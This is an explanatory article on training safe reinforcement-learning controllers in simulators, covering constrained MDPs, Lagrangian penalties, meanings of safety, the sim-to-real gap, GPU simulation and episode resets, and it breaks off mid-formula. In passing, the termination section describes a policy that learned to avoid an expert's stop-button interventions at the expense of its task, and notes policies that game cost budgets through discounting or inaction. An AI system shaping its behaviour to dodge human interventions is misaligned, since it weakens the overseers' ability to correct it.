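# Training safe policies in simulators: when learned constraint satisfaction carries over to the real world

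## What does it mean to train a safe policy in a simulator?

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a score for each result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Researchers have used it to play Go, drive cars, make four-legged robots walk and regulate blood glucose. The program's early actions are close to random, so engineers usually train it in a simulator, a program that imitates the real system, and then install the finished controller on the real system. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the controller may do. For example, a robot should not hit people, and a power grid controller should not damage the grid. A controller that stays within these limits in the simulator may still break them on the real system.

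Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give two reasons for training in simulation. First, a learner on the real system has to visit harmful states to learn to avoid them, but in a simulator it can try unsafe behaviour at no real risk. Second, simulated experience is often orders of magnitude cheaper and faster to collect.

### One controller, piece by piece

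For example, a small remote-controlled car might have to drive to a marked spot on the floor without touching the cones in between. This is close to actual practice, since *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies for a remote-controlled race car in simulation and then ran them on the real car.

A computer reads the car's sensors and sets the steering and throttle many times a second. The *state* describes the situation at that moment: where the car is, which way it points, how fast it moves and where the cones stand. The *action* is the pair of steering and throttle commands. The *dynamics* are the rule, possibly random, that gives the next state from the current state and action. For the car, they depend on the motor, the tyres and the floor. The *policy*, written π, is the learned rule that maps the car's observations to its actions. It is usually a neural network, and training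 adjusts the network's weights. Much of the theory assumes that the sensors reveal the whole state, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents as a simplification.

Each action produces two numbers. The *reward* measures progress on the task, here the distance gained towards the marked spot. The *cost* measures unsafe behaviour, here 1 for any step in which the car touches a cone and 0 otherwise. Someone has to write the rules for both. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a set of simulated test tasks for safe reinforcement learning, a robot incurs cost when it enters a hazardous area, moves a fragile vase or touches a pillar, and in some tasks the cost depends on its speed.

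A *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. A reward t steps ahead enters the total multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one. Applied to cost, the same weighting has an awkward effect: a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a collision at the start, though the cone is just as flat. Tangri and Calliess give reward and cost separate discount factors, which lets a designer look further ahead for safety than for the task. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the cost over an episode of fixed length, with no discount at all. (An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.)

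### The constrained problem

With these pieces, the standard formal problem fits on one line:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] is the expected total reward and C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] is the expected total cost. The letter E stands for an average over everything random: the starting state, the dynamics and any random choices in the policy itself. The number d is the *cost budget*, the largest expected total cost that a policy may incur and still count as safe. The whole construction is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action and not on the earlier history. A designer can also write several costs, each with its own budget.

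Training a safe policy in a simulator involves two CMDPs, one for the simulator and one for the real world. In Tangri and Calliess's formulation, they share their states, actions, rewards and costs, and differ only in their dynamics and in where episodes start. The same policy can therefore have a different expected cost in each. Training brings the expected cost in the simulator below the budget, but the policy's safety in the real world depends on its expected cost there.

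In OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), Ray and colleagues argue against folding the cost into the reward as a fixed penalty, because before running the algorithm nobody can work out which penalty corresponds to a desired level of safety. Too small a penalty yields unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may leave the learner unable to learn anything. In their example, a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving becomes the best strategy. In a constrained problem, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, which a budget can express directly, beyond which reducing the cost further makes the system no safer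 in any useful sense.

Separate costs may also carry over better from task to task. A reward for assembling one product is of little use in training a robot to assemble another, but a cost for striking a human applies to both. Critics answer that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function, so constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues concede that someone must still specify the cost, but reply that the techniques for learning rewards from human judgements can also be used to learn costs. The car's budget still covers only the hazards that someone has included in the cost function.

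### How the multiplier works

The most common way to solve a CMDP automates the adjustable fine. The Lagrangian method attaches a multiplier λ (lambda), which is never negative, to the cost and merges the two objectives into a single score:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

In each training iteration, the algorithm runs the current policy in the simulator and estimates its reward and cost. It then changes the policy's weights slightly to raise L while holding the multiplier λ fixed. Finally, it updates λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)), where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds its budget, which penalizes unsafe behaviour more heavily, and falls once the cost drops below the budget, which gives the reward more influence again.

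Suppose the car knows only two driving styles. The fast style earns a reward of 10 per episode and touches cones 8 times, while the slow style earns 7 and touches a cone once. The budget is 2 touches. With a penalty of λ per touch, the fast style scores 10 − 8λ and the slow one 7 − λ, leaving out the budget term, which is the same for both. The fast style therefore scores higher when λ is below 3/7, or about 0.43. A designer who had to fix the penalty before training would need to know this threshold, which depends on rewards and touch counts that are not yet known.

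Training starts at λ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, and the car adopts the better-scoring style in each round. The fast style exceeds the budget by 6, so λ rises to 0.6 and the slow style then scores better. The slow style is 1 under budget, so λ falls by 0.1 a round until it reaches 0.4, where the fast style scores better again and λ rises to 1.0. The run then repeats a cycle of six slow rounds and one fast round. The average cost over the cycle is (6 × 1 + 8) / 7 = 2, exactly the budget. But an engineer who stops training on the fast round gets a policy with four times the permitted cost.

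In real training, the policy changes in small steps, which reduces the swings but doesn't eliminate them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this oscillation as a widely recognised problem even for methods with a single multiplier. One way to damp it is to replace the plain update of λ with a proportional-integral-derivative controller, the same device that keeps an oven at a set temperature. Whatever the update rule, the cost of the deployed policy needs to be measured separately, because the average over a training run combines the costs of many different policies.

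Ray and colleagues compared PPO, a standard learning algorithm that does not use the cost signal, with a Lagrangian version of it on 18 simulated navigation tasks. On average, the Lagrangian version reduced the excess over the cost budget to 2.6% of plain PPO's and earned 24% of its reward. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, it also came close to the budget, but its average reward was practically zero. Cost should therefore be reported together with reward, because a policy can satisfy a constraint by doing nothing useful.

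### Three meanings of "safe"

Suppose the two-style car chose the fast style at random in one episode out of seven and the slow style otherwise. Its expected cost would be exactly 2, and its reward would be higher than with the slow style alone. This policy counts as safe under the CMDP, even though the car sometimes drives recklessly. Whether that is acceptable depends on what "safe" means, and researchers use the word for at least three different requirements.

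The CMDP only requires the expected total cost to stay within a budget. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021), a review of both control theory and reinforcement learning, places this requirement at the lowest of its three levels of safety. Methods at this level encourage a policy to satisfy the constraints but don't guarantee that it will at each step.

A stricter requirement is that the system stay within a safe set of states for the whole horizon with high probability. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a limit on the probability that the state is unsafe at one or more steps from 0 to H, and call it a joint chance constraint. Small risks at each step accumulate over the horizon. A car that is safe with probability 99.9% at each step, independently of the other steps, gets through 1,000 steps without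 a violation only 37% of the time.

The strictest requirement allows no violation at any step. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only once the glass stands on a stable surface. Dropping even one glass violates this requirement, however low the average rate of drops.

In the experiments of Ray and colleagues, episodes last 1,000 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the budget is 25 per episode. A policy that touched a cone on exactly 20 steps of every episode would have an expected cost of 20, so it would meet the budget. But it would also break the no-violation rule 20 times per episode and leave the safe set in every episode.

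A second policy might drive without touching a cone in 98 episodes out of 100 and spend the other two entirely in contact with cones. Its expected cost is 2 × 1,000 / 100, which is again 20, so the two policies get the same result under an expected-cost budget. The second policy would pass a whole-horizon test that tolerates failure in 5% of episodes but fail the no-violation rule. Either policy may be tolerable if a unit of cost represents a scuffed cone, but neither is if it represents an injured person. In that case, the designer chose the wrong definition of safety before training began.

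A small enough budget for expected unsafe steps also limits the probability of a violation, because the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace the whole-horizon requirement with a more tractable one. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode guarantees that at most 1% of episodes contain a violation, but a budget of 25 guarantees nothing about that probability, since the bound exceeds 1. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) reports that a limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe region is often hard to enforce with CMDP methods, since they constrain it only indirectly, through expected cost. A budget of zero would rule out violations, because costs are never negative, but no policy can meet it if a random disturbance can push the car into a cone whatever the car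 does.

All of these statements refer to particular dynamics. A policy with no violations in a million simulated episodes has a strong record under the simulator's dynamics, but the real system's dynamics may differ.

### Models, simulators and the real system

How far the two rules differ depends partly on what kind of imitation the engineers built. A *simplified model* is a small set of equations that describes only a system's main behaviour. A common one for cars is the bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one. Engineers can often analyse such equations by hand and prove that a controller keeps within its limits, as long as the equations and their stated error bounds hold. A *high-fidelity simulator* is a program that reproduces the system in detail, including contact, delay and sensor noise. It is usually too complicated to analyse by hand, so engineers study it by running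 it many times.

Brunke and colleagues connect these tools to two research traditions. Control theory starts from a given model and offers guarantees for known operating conditions. Reinforcement learning starts from data and adapts easily to new settings, but without formal guarantees. Safe policies trained in simulation draw on both, a combination that Brunke and colleagues consider promising.

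*Zero-shot transfer* means using a policy on the real system without training it further there. As and colleagues require the policy to keep its real cost within the budget even though the learner has never interacted with the real system. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between simulated and real behaviour, and the resulting change in a policy's reward or cost. It can matter even when training anticipates it. As and colleagues tested policies trained with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physical parameters during training, on the race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The policies met the cost budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both real machines, in five trials with the car and ten with the Go1.

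### The 2016 proposal

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed "simulated exploration" among several ways to keep a learning system from causing harm while it explores. They reasoned that a system has fewer chances to cause a catastrophe if it does more of its exploring in simulation. They suggested that it might learn about danger there and then explore more conservatively in the real world. Training robots in simulators was already common, so they thought that advances in simulation aimed at exploration would fit easily into existing practice.

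They thought some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures many complex situations perfectly. They also pointed to an open problem for systems that alternate between learning and deployment. Such a system has to decide whether an update is safe by combining simulated runs of the new policy, which are somewhat inaccurate about the consequences, with accurate real records, which come from a different policy. In 2026, Tangri and Calliess address a version of this problem with a test that uses real data from the old policy to decide whether a simulation-trained policy may replace it.

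In 2019 Ray and colleagues, again including Amodei, predicted that the difficulty of simulating complex systems and human behaviour would push training out of simulators and into the real world. That has not become the norm for high-stakes systems. Tangri and Calliess write in November 2026 that policies for these systems are rarely trained where they will be used. Zero-shot transfer goes further than the 2016 proposal by leaving out real-world exploration altogether. It also leaves out the added caution, unless the training method builds some in or a separate safety filter provides it by checking each action before the system carries it out.

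## What does training in simulation save, and what does it still cost?

Learning by trial and error takes a very large number of trials. As and colleagues trained policies for 5 million steps with the SAC algorithm and 200 million with PPO, where a step is one action and its result. PPO needs far more steps because it discards its experience after each update, while SAC stores and reuses it. Each run took under an hour on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

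Their walking task for the four-legged Go1 comes from the collection of simulated robot tasks in *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025). Zakka and colleagues run their walking policies on the real robot at 50 actions per second. At that rate, 200 million steps would take 4 million seconds, or 46 days of nonstop walking, and even 5 million steps would take 28 hours. The simulator ran the 200 million steps more than 1,100 times faster.

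Those 46 days don't include the time between attempts. Real trials also use up equipment, energy and the time of people who supervise and reset the machine, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that a two-legged robot would have to run continuously for months to complete the tens of millions of steps it needs. At 50 steps per second, 50 million steps take less than 12 days, so the estimate makes sense only if the controller is slower or there are long breaks for repairs.

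### Where the savings come from

Training in simulation saves, in part, by avoiding physical damage. *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (Evans, Betz and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulated racing experiment in which a conventional learner crashed in nearly every episode at first, and its scores levelled off only after about 20,000 steps. After a simulated crash, the only loss is the time it takes to restore the starting state.

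A simulator can also run faster than real time, because it can compute the next state as soon as it has the current one. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a set of household tasks for a simulated humanoid, runs at 7 to 11 times real time with a single copy of the robot on a workstation with an RTX 5090. With three simulated cameras, the speed falls to 4 to 6 times real time. At that pace, 46 days of experience would take more than a week, so most of the speed in As and colleagues' run must come from running many copies at once.

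Finally, a simulator can repeat a rare situation. Its state is a list of numbers that a program can save and reload as often as needed, whereas nobody can put a real robot back on the same wet patch at exactly the same speed and lean. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, use this to train a humanoid to copy human movements. They regularly test the policy on every movement and start some training episodes shortly before the moments where it fails. Engineers can also make rare disturbances common. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) shove a simulated humanoid every 5 to 10 seconds, and every 1 to 3 seconds in the hardest version.

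### How a graphics processor runs thousands of robots

A graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers. A GPU simulator keeps the states of thousands of robots in one table, so a single instruction can update the left knee of every robot, and all the robots advance one step together. The policy network reads the table and returns an action for each robot, and the GPU computes the rewards and costs as well. Zakka and colleagues say this is fast because a typical GPU is far more powerful than a typical CPU (a computer's main processor) and because the whole loop of acting and learning stays on the GPU.

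As and colleagues credit Rudin and colleagues' *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with showing that consumer GPUs could reduce hours of real experience to minutes. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) note that safety research still relied mostly on CPU simulators. They built a set of GPU tasks modelled partly on Safety-Gymnasium and timed three tasks that exist in both, using the same machine. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few copies of a task running at once, but it levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 copies. CRAX kept gaining speed up to thousands of copies and peaked at 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's best rate.

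Running more copies of a simulation in parallel brings diminishing returns, especially when the physics is complicated. In tests of the physics engine *Alloy* (2026) on one NVIDIA L4, going from 1 copy to 64 multiplied throughput by about 39 for a robot arm, 20 for a cotton sheet and 13 for poured liquid. Ou, Naheen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger spread between tasks in *CRESSim-Neo*, a simulator for surgical robots. Balancing a pole on a cart ran at 2.03 million steps per second with 8,192 copies, but pushing a soft body stopped getting faster at around 512 copies and reached only 8,860 steps per second.

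| Task | Hardware | Steps per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household humanoid with three cameras, one copy | RTX 5090 | 210–278 | *BiGym 2.0* |
| Pushing a soft body | RTX 4090 | 8,860 | Ou and colleagues |
| Humanoid under a speed limit | H100 | about 340,000 | Tomilin and colleagues |
| Go1 walking on flat ground, including learning | A100 | 417,000 | Zakka and colleagues |
| Simple robot avoiding hazards | H100 | about 1 million | Tomilin and colleagues |
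| Balancing a pole on a cart | RTX 4090 | 2.03 million | Ou and colleagues |

These rates come from different tasks on different hardware, and a step covers a different length of time in each, so the table shows the range of rates but doesn't rank them. A faster simulator doesn't always make training faster. When Zakka and colleagues trained a policy to balance a pole from camera images, physics, rendering and choosing actions took only 9% of the time, and most of the rest went into updating the neural network. But for soft tissue and fluids, Ou and colleagues found that simulation took up most of the training time.

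### What the speed is good for

Seo and colleagues trained humanoids to walk over rough ground in 15 minutes on one RTX 4090 and ran their policies on real robots. In November 2026, Bohlinger and Peters reported learning a similar walking task in 0.77 minutes on four H100s, not counting start-up and compilation, which add 20 seconds to about 3 minutes. Their policy trains mostly inside a neural network that was trained to imitate the simulator and runs about 65 times faster. The network adds a second layer of approximation between the policy and the real robot, and so far they have tested the policy only in simulation.

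Cutting training from an hour to a minute matters because engineers usually have to train a policy more than once. Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers train a policy, try it on the robot, discover something the simulator left out, correct the simulator and train again. Faster training shortens each cycle, but engineers still need a real robot to find these omissions.

Faster simulation also makes safety comparisons more reliable, because researchers can repeat each training run more times. Two runs with identical settings can produce quite different policies because they start from different random numbers. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on their easiest tasks and found that the margin of error on the final score fell from about 90% of the average with two runs to 22% with five. Their full study took two weeks on one H100 GPU, and they estimate that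 the same work on Safety-Gymnasium would have taken close to a year.

The study covered eight tasks at three difficulty levels. The Lagrangian version of PPO stayed within the cost budget in 23 of the 24 combinations but didn't earn high rewards, much as Ray and colleagues had found in 2019. P3O most often earned the highest reward among the safe policies, but it exceeded the budget in 7 combinations.

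### What the simulator still costs

Someone has to build the simulator first. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) calls the traditional task-by-task approach costly and hard to scale. World Labs has an interest in making this claim because it is developing a system to automate the work, but its examples are plausible. An object's weight and friction may be uncertain, and cables and packaging deform in ways that simple models don't capture.

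To calibrate their simulation of a robot hand that turns a cube, Zakka and colleagues dismantled a servo motor and measured its rotor, which weighs 2 grams and has a radius of 4.12 millimetres. Treating the rotor as a uniform disc gives an inertia of ½mr². The gearbox has a ratio of 288.35 and multiplies this inertia by the square of that ratio, about 83,000. Because inertia depends on the square of the radius, a 5% error in measuring the radius changes the simulated inertia by about 10%. Friction was too hard to measure accurately, so they set it at 10% of the maximum torque and varied it widely during training.

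Training the hand then took 30 minutes on two RTX 4090s. In ten real trials, it made between 1 and 27 successful turns in a row before failing, with a median of 3.5. The cube often got stuck between the fingers and the palm, and sometimes two fingers locked together because the cheap hardware flexed.

Checking the result also takes trials on the real robot. Zakka and colleagues spent 10 minutes on 16 A100s training a robot arm to turn a foam block, then tested it 35 times on the real arm. It succeeded in 85.7% of the trials, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. That may be good enough for an ordinary manipulation task, but 35 trials are far too few to show whether the arm stays within a safety limit that it may break only once in a thousand attempts.

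In some fields, these drawbacks have helped make other methods attractive. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for controlling robot hands. In 2023, methods trained in simulation outnumbered those trained on human demonstrations by 13 to 4, but in 2025, 22 of 34 methods were trained on demonstrations. Designers who use demonstrations don't have to write a reward, but someone has to collect the demonstrations.

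People are harder to simulate than motors because they react to what the car does. A technician can weigh a motor's rotor, but recordings of pedestrians near human drivers don't show how those pedestrians would react to a new policy. Most safety benchmarks leave this problem out. In CRAX's navigation tasks, the hazards are obstacles and marked zones, and the closest thing to another road user is a goal that moves at a fixed speed.

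### Detail, speed and rare events

Detailed physics takes longer to compute, so engineers often leave some of it out. In Zakka and colleagues' task of walking on command, only the robot's feet can collide with anything, so a cost for two legs striking each other would always be zero, however badly the policy moved. To prevent such collisions, As and colleagues instead assigned a cost when a joint came near the end of its range. They could also measure this reliably on the real robot.

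Adding detail has a price of its own, because a slower simulator shows the learner fewer dangerous moments. The expected number of unsafe events in a training run is:

steps per second × seconds of computing × probability of an event per step

Suppose an unsafe event happens once in 10 million steps, and an engineer has one hour on an RTX 4090. At the speed of Ou and colleagues' cart-and-pole task, the hour yields 7.3 billion steps and about 730 unsafe events. At the speed of their soft-body task, it yields 32 million steps and about 3 events, with a 4% chance of none. If the event is ten times rarer, the cart-and-pole task still produces about 73, but the soft-body task has a 73% chance of producing none, in which case the learner can't learn to avoid it.

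Simulator speed also limits testing. If n independent steps pass without a violation, an engineer can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 3/n per step. For a controller that acts 50 times a second, an hour without a violation on the slow simulator rules out only violations more frequent than one every 59 hours of operation, while an hour on the fast one rules out any more frequent than one every year and a half. Steps within an episode aren't fully independent, so both figures are optimistic, and they apply only to the simulated system.

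The two speeds come from different tasks, so comparing them exaggerates how much adding detail slows a single model. A fairer comparison is a two-legged robot in Zakka and colleagues' collection, which trained at about 120,000 steps per second on flat ground and 30,000 on rough ground. Even there, the slower speed produces only a quarter as many rare events for the same money. Engineers can recover some of the lost events by starting episodes close to danger or shoving the robot more often, if they already know which dangers to look for.

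### Learning on the real machine under a supervisor

The alternative is to train on the real machine and prevent crashes. Evans and colleagues did this with a racing car one-tenth the size of a Formula One car, starting from an untrained network. The network proposed a steering angle ten times a second. A supervisor program used a simple model of the car to predict the state that angle would lead to, then checked whether that state was on a list of safe states. If it wasn't, a conventional controller steered the car back towards the middle of the track.

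To make the list, Evans and colleagues divided the track into small squares and the car's heading into 41 directions. They began with every state on the track and repeatedly deleted those from which no steering angle led to another state on the list. The car can always keep going without a crash from any state that remains, as long as the model is right.

The learner lost a point each time the supervisor stepped in and received no other reward. It learned to drive in two laps, about 800 steps, without a crash. Training took around 10 minutes, including pauses for the car's small computer to train the network. Evans and colleagues then removed the supervisor and compared the car with one trained for 30,000 steps in simulation. On the real track, the car trained with the supervisor steered much more smoothly and finished a lap in 32.5 seconds, while the simulation-trained car took 35.5.

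They conclude that training on the car bypasses the sim-to-real gap. But the supervised learner also had a different reward, and it already steered far more smoothly when they compared the two in simulation, with an average steering angle of 0.03 radians against 0.30. So much of its advantage may come from the supervisor and the reward rather than from learning on the real car.

The supervisor needed a map of the track, a model of the car, a backup controller and a constant speed of 2 metres per second. Its list of states is practical only because each state consists of just a position and a heading. With 40 squares along each metre and 41 headings, each square metre of track takes 65,600 entries, and adding 20 possible speeds would raise that to about 1.3 million. The Unitree G1 humanoid has 29 joints, and a grid with just ten positions per joint would need 10²⁹ entries.

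A person can supervise the training instead of a program. Evans and colleagues cite an earlier project in which a safety driver sat in a real car and took over whenever its position seemed unsafe. This removes the need for a list of safe states, but it requires the driver's full attention throughout training. With a program as supervisor, part of the sim-to-real gap remains. The policy learns from the real car, but its protection from crashes depends on a simplified model of that car, which could be wrong if the floor is slippery.

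## What does a policy learn when every unsafe event ends in a reset?

When a simulated robot falls over, the training program usually stops there, stands the robot up and starts another run. This saves a lot of computing, but it gives the policy no practice at anything that comes after a fall.

At each training step, the policy picks an action, the simulator computes the next state, and a test checks that state for an unsafe event. If the test finds one, the program marks that step as the last of its run and resets the simulator to a starting state, usually with some random variation. mjlab, a software library for training robots in simulation, includes tests that end a run when the robot tilts too far or its body sinks below a minimum height.

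The alternative is to let the run continue and add up the cost. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, a robot drives to a series of targets among hazardous areas, and the run lasts 1,000 steps however often the robot enters a hazard. With a simulated car on the easier version, Ji and colleagues measured an average cost of 59 per run for plain PPO, against a limit of 25. If the run had ended at the first hazard, most of that cost would not have been recorded.

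The driving simulator MetaDrive offers both designs. According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, a crash in the standard version ends the run with a reward of −5, while in the version for safety research the car keeps driving after hitting a vehicle or an object. The developers wanted to study safety in extremely dangerous traffic and found that ending runs too often makes training too hard to complete.

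In other tasks, resets make training possible. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained three simulated robots to hop or walk. Both of their learning algorithms succeeded only when a fall ended the run. Without a reset, a robot that falls early in a long run can spend the rest of it thrashing on the floor, which teaches it little about walking.

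### The cost of a run that ends early

If the first violation has a cost of 1 and ends the run, the total cost of a run is either 0 or 1. The expected undiscounted cost then equals the probability of a violation, whereas in runs that continue after a violation it is only an upper bound on that probability. A cost budget of 25, copied from a task where runs continue, would allow a violation in every run.

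Discounting breaks this equality. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 300 counts for 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A robot that acts 50 times a second and falls over after six seconds in every run therefore has an expected discounted cost of about 0.049, which satisfies a budget of 0.05 despite a failure rate of 100%. These settings are realistic. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a study of learning with a recovery controller, trains its constrained baselines with a cost of 1 per fall and a cost discount of 0.99. It also reports the number of falls, which is a better measure for judging a policy.

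### When crashing pays

Ending a run also cancels all the rewards that would have followed. That is a punishment only if those rewards are positive. Suppose a robot earns −1 at each step, to make it hurry, and 100 steps remain. Continuing to the end costs

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹ = (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 63

With a crash penalty of 50, crashing is the better choice as long as at least 69 steps remain. If each step earned +1 instead, the same crash would lose the policy 50 from the penalty and another 63 in missed rewards.

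Standard tasks differ in how they reward the step that ends an episode. *SafeExplorer* reports that the simulated runner HalfCheetah gets −1 for that step and the four-legged Go1 gets 0, while the four-legged Ant still gets its bonus of 1 for being healthy, minus small penalties for effort and contact. In a maze with lava, Sun and colleagues penalize the agent 0.1 per step for at most 32 steps, and 10 for stepping into the lava. The step penalties can never total more than 3.2, so the agent can't lower its total penalty by entering the lava to end the episode early.

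It's harder to choose the penalty when the crash comes some time after the mistake that caused it. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state *irrecoverable* if it isn't itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. Suppose the small remote-controlled car drives at 2 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs half a metre to stop. If a cone stands 40 centimetres ahead and there is no room to steer around it, the car hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the cone.

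Thomas and colleagues assume that a violation follows within some number of steps, H*, of entering any irrecoverable state. In their formulation, the learner stays in the unsafe state forever and receives −C at every step. If r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest rewards for a step, the best policy always avoids both violations and irrecoverable states when

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

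The proof compares the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the learner can earn at most r_max per step for H* steps and then gets −C per step forever, for a discounted return of at most (r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*) / (1 − γ). After a safe action, it can stay safe forever and earn at least r_min / (1 − γ). The condition makes the first return smaller than the second.

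With rewards between −1 and 0, a discount factor of 0.99 and a crash within 5 steps of the mistake, the per-step penalty C has to exceed 1.05, which is equivalent to a single penalty of 105. If the crash can come 300 steps after the mistake, the single penalty has to exceed about 2,040, because the longer delay discounts it much more.

Engineers only have to list the violations, and the learner works out which states are irrecoverable under the dynamics it trains on. Those states may differ in the real world. If the real floor is slippery and the car brakes at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs a metre to stop, so it can't avoid a cone 70 centimetres ahead that it could avoid in the simulator. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) uses a similar five-state example to prove that the best policy in a simulator can fail completely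 in reality. In that example, the policy's shortest path to the goal runs through a state from which the real system can't recover.

In Thomas and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots, raising the penalty C reduced the number of violations but slowed learning of the task. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes one reason this can happen. Most attempts fail early in training, so the learner gives nearly every state a low value and can't distinguish risky states from safe ones. In one of the paper's examples, the policy learned to avoid water but never completed the task.

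### What goes unlearned

A policy trained with resets has never had to act after a violation. On the real system it may need to, because a wet patch or a shove can make even a good policy violate a constraint. Sun and colleagues don't see the missing experience as a loss, since an ideal policy never breaks its constraints and so never needs to recover. That argument works in a simulator, where the policy can count on the dynamics it was trained with.

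Sun and colleagues describe a task on which their method fails. The learner starts inside a rectangle whose border costs 1 to cross, and the budget allows one crossing. If the run ends at the first cost, every attempt to leave ends at the border, so the policy never learns how to behave outside.

The same gap affects how much harm a failure does. A human driver who hits a cone will brake. A network that was never trained on states with a cone under the bumper will still output a steering angle and a throttle setting, but training hasn't shaped those outputs, so it could apply full throttle as easily as brake. The policy learns neither recovery nor damage control because each episode resets before it can practise them, and training for longer with the same resets won't change that.

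Ending the run also penalizes violations without regard to their severity. A brush against a cone and a head-on collision both stop the flow of rewards. Worse, the penalty depends on when the violation happens. If each step earns 1 and a run lasts 1,000 steps, then without discounting, a light touch at step 10 forfeits 990 and a collision at step 990 forfeits only 10. The standard partial solution is for training software to distinguish *termination*, after which the learner assigns the future a value of zero, from *truncation*, where the run merely stops and the learner estimates the value of what would have followed. MetaDrive and mjlab treat reaching the time limit as truncation, so being close to the limit doesn't reduce the penalty for a crash.

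The choice between termination and truncation can determine what a policy learns. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert watches the policy and presses a stop button when it goes wrong. When the researchers treated each stop as a termination, the policy learned to avoid stops above all else and its success rate collapsed. They had set the penalty for a stop to zero, but the loss of future reward still acted as a penalty, so they switched to truncation.

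Letting runs continue doesn't by itself account for severity either. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) point out in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that a summed cost treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. They instead measure the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in each run and average it over runs. This measure distinguishes the two cone-touching policies that share an expected cost of 20. The policy with 20 scattered touches in every run scores 1, while the policy that stays in contact throughout 2% of its runs scores 20. Duration is only a proxy for severity, though, because a fatal collision can last only one step.

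### Starting somewhere else

The easiest remedy is to change where runs begin. Engineers can start some runs shortly before a failure, as Bohlinger and Peters do, and others after a fall, with the robot on its back and the fall test switched off. Thomas and colleagues similarly use a learned model to generate ten-step runs from states the learner has already visited, so that it meets many dangers inside the model. On four simulated robots, their method matched or beat the rewards of several safe-learning methods with a fraction of the violations.

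Varied starting states also help with a side effect of resets that Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. If every run begins in the middle of a room and ends at the first touch of lava, the learner visits little beyond the middle. The researchers added a small memory network that summarises the last few steps, and it improved learning most clearly when runs always started from the same place. In their easy maze, this version succeeded in all 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Lagrangian PPO and 2 for the same learner without the memory or the early endings. In the hard maze it succeeded in 8 of 10, and no other method succeeded in more than 2.

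Sun and colleagues link the two designs with a formal result. An *early-terminated* problem drops the cost constraint but ends the run with a fixed final reward when the total cost exceeds the budget. If the dynamics are deterministic and this final reward is low enough, the best policy for this problem is also the best policy for the original constrained problem. Applying this result exactly requires giving the learner its remaining budget as an input. In practice, Sun and colleagues set the budget to zero and end the run at the first cost, which is why their method fails on the rectangle.

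### Ending the rewards but not the run

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, keep the mathematics of termination but drop the reset. When their robot breaks a constraint, the simulation continues from that very state, while the algorithm scales down all the rewards from that step onwards. The larger the violation, the larger the cut. The policy maximises

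E[ Σ_t ( Π_{k≤t} γ(1 − δ_k) ) r_t ]

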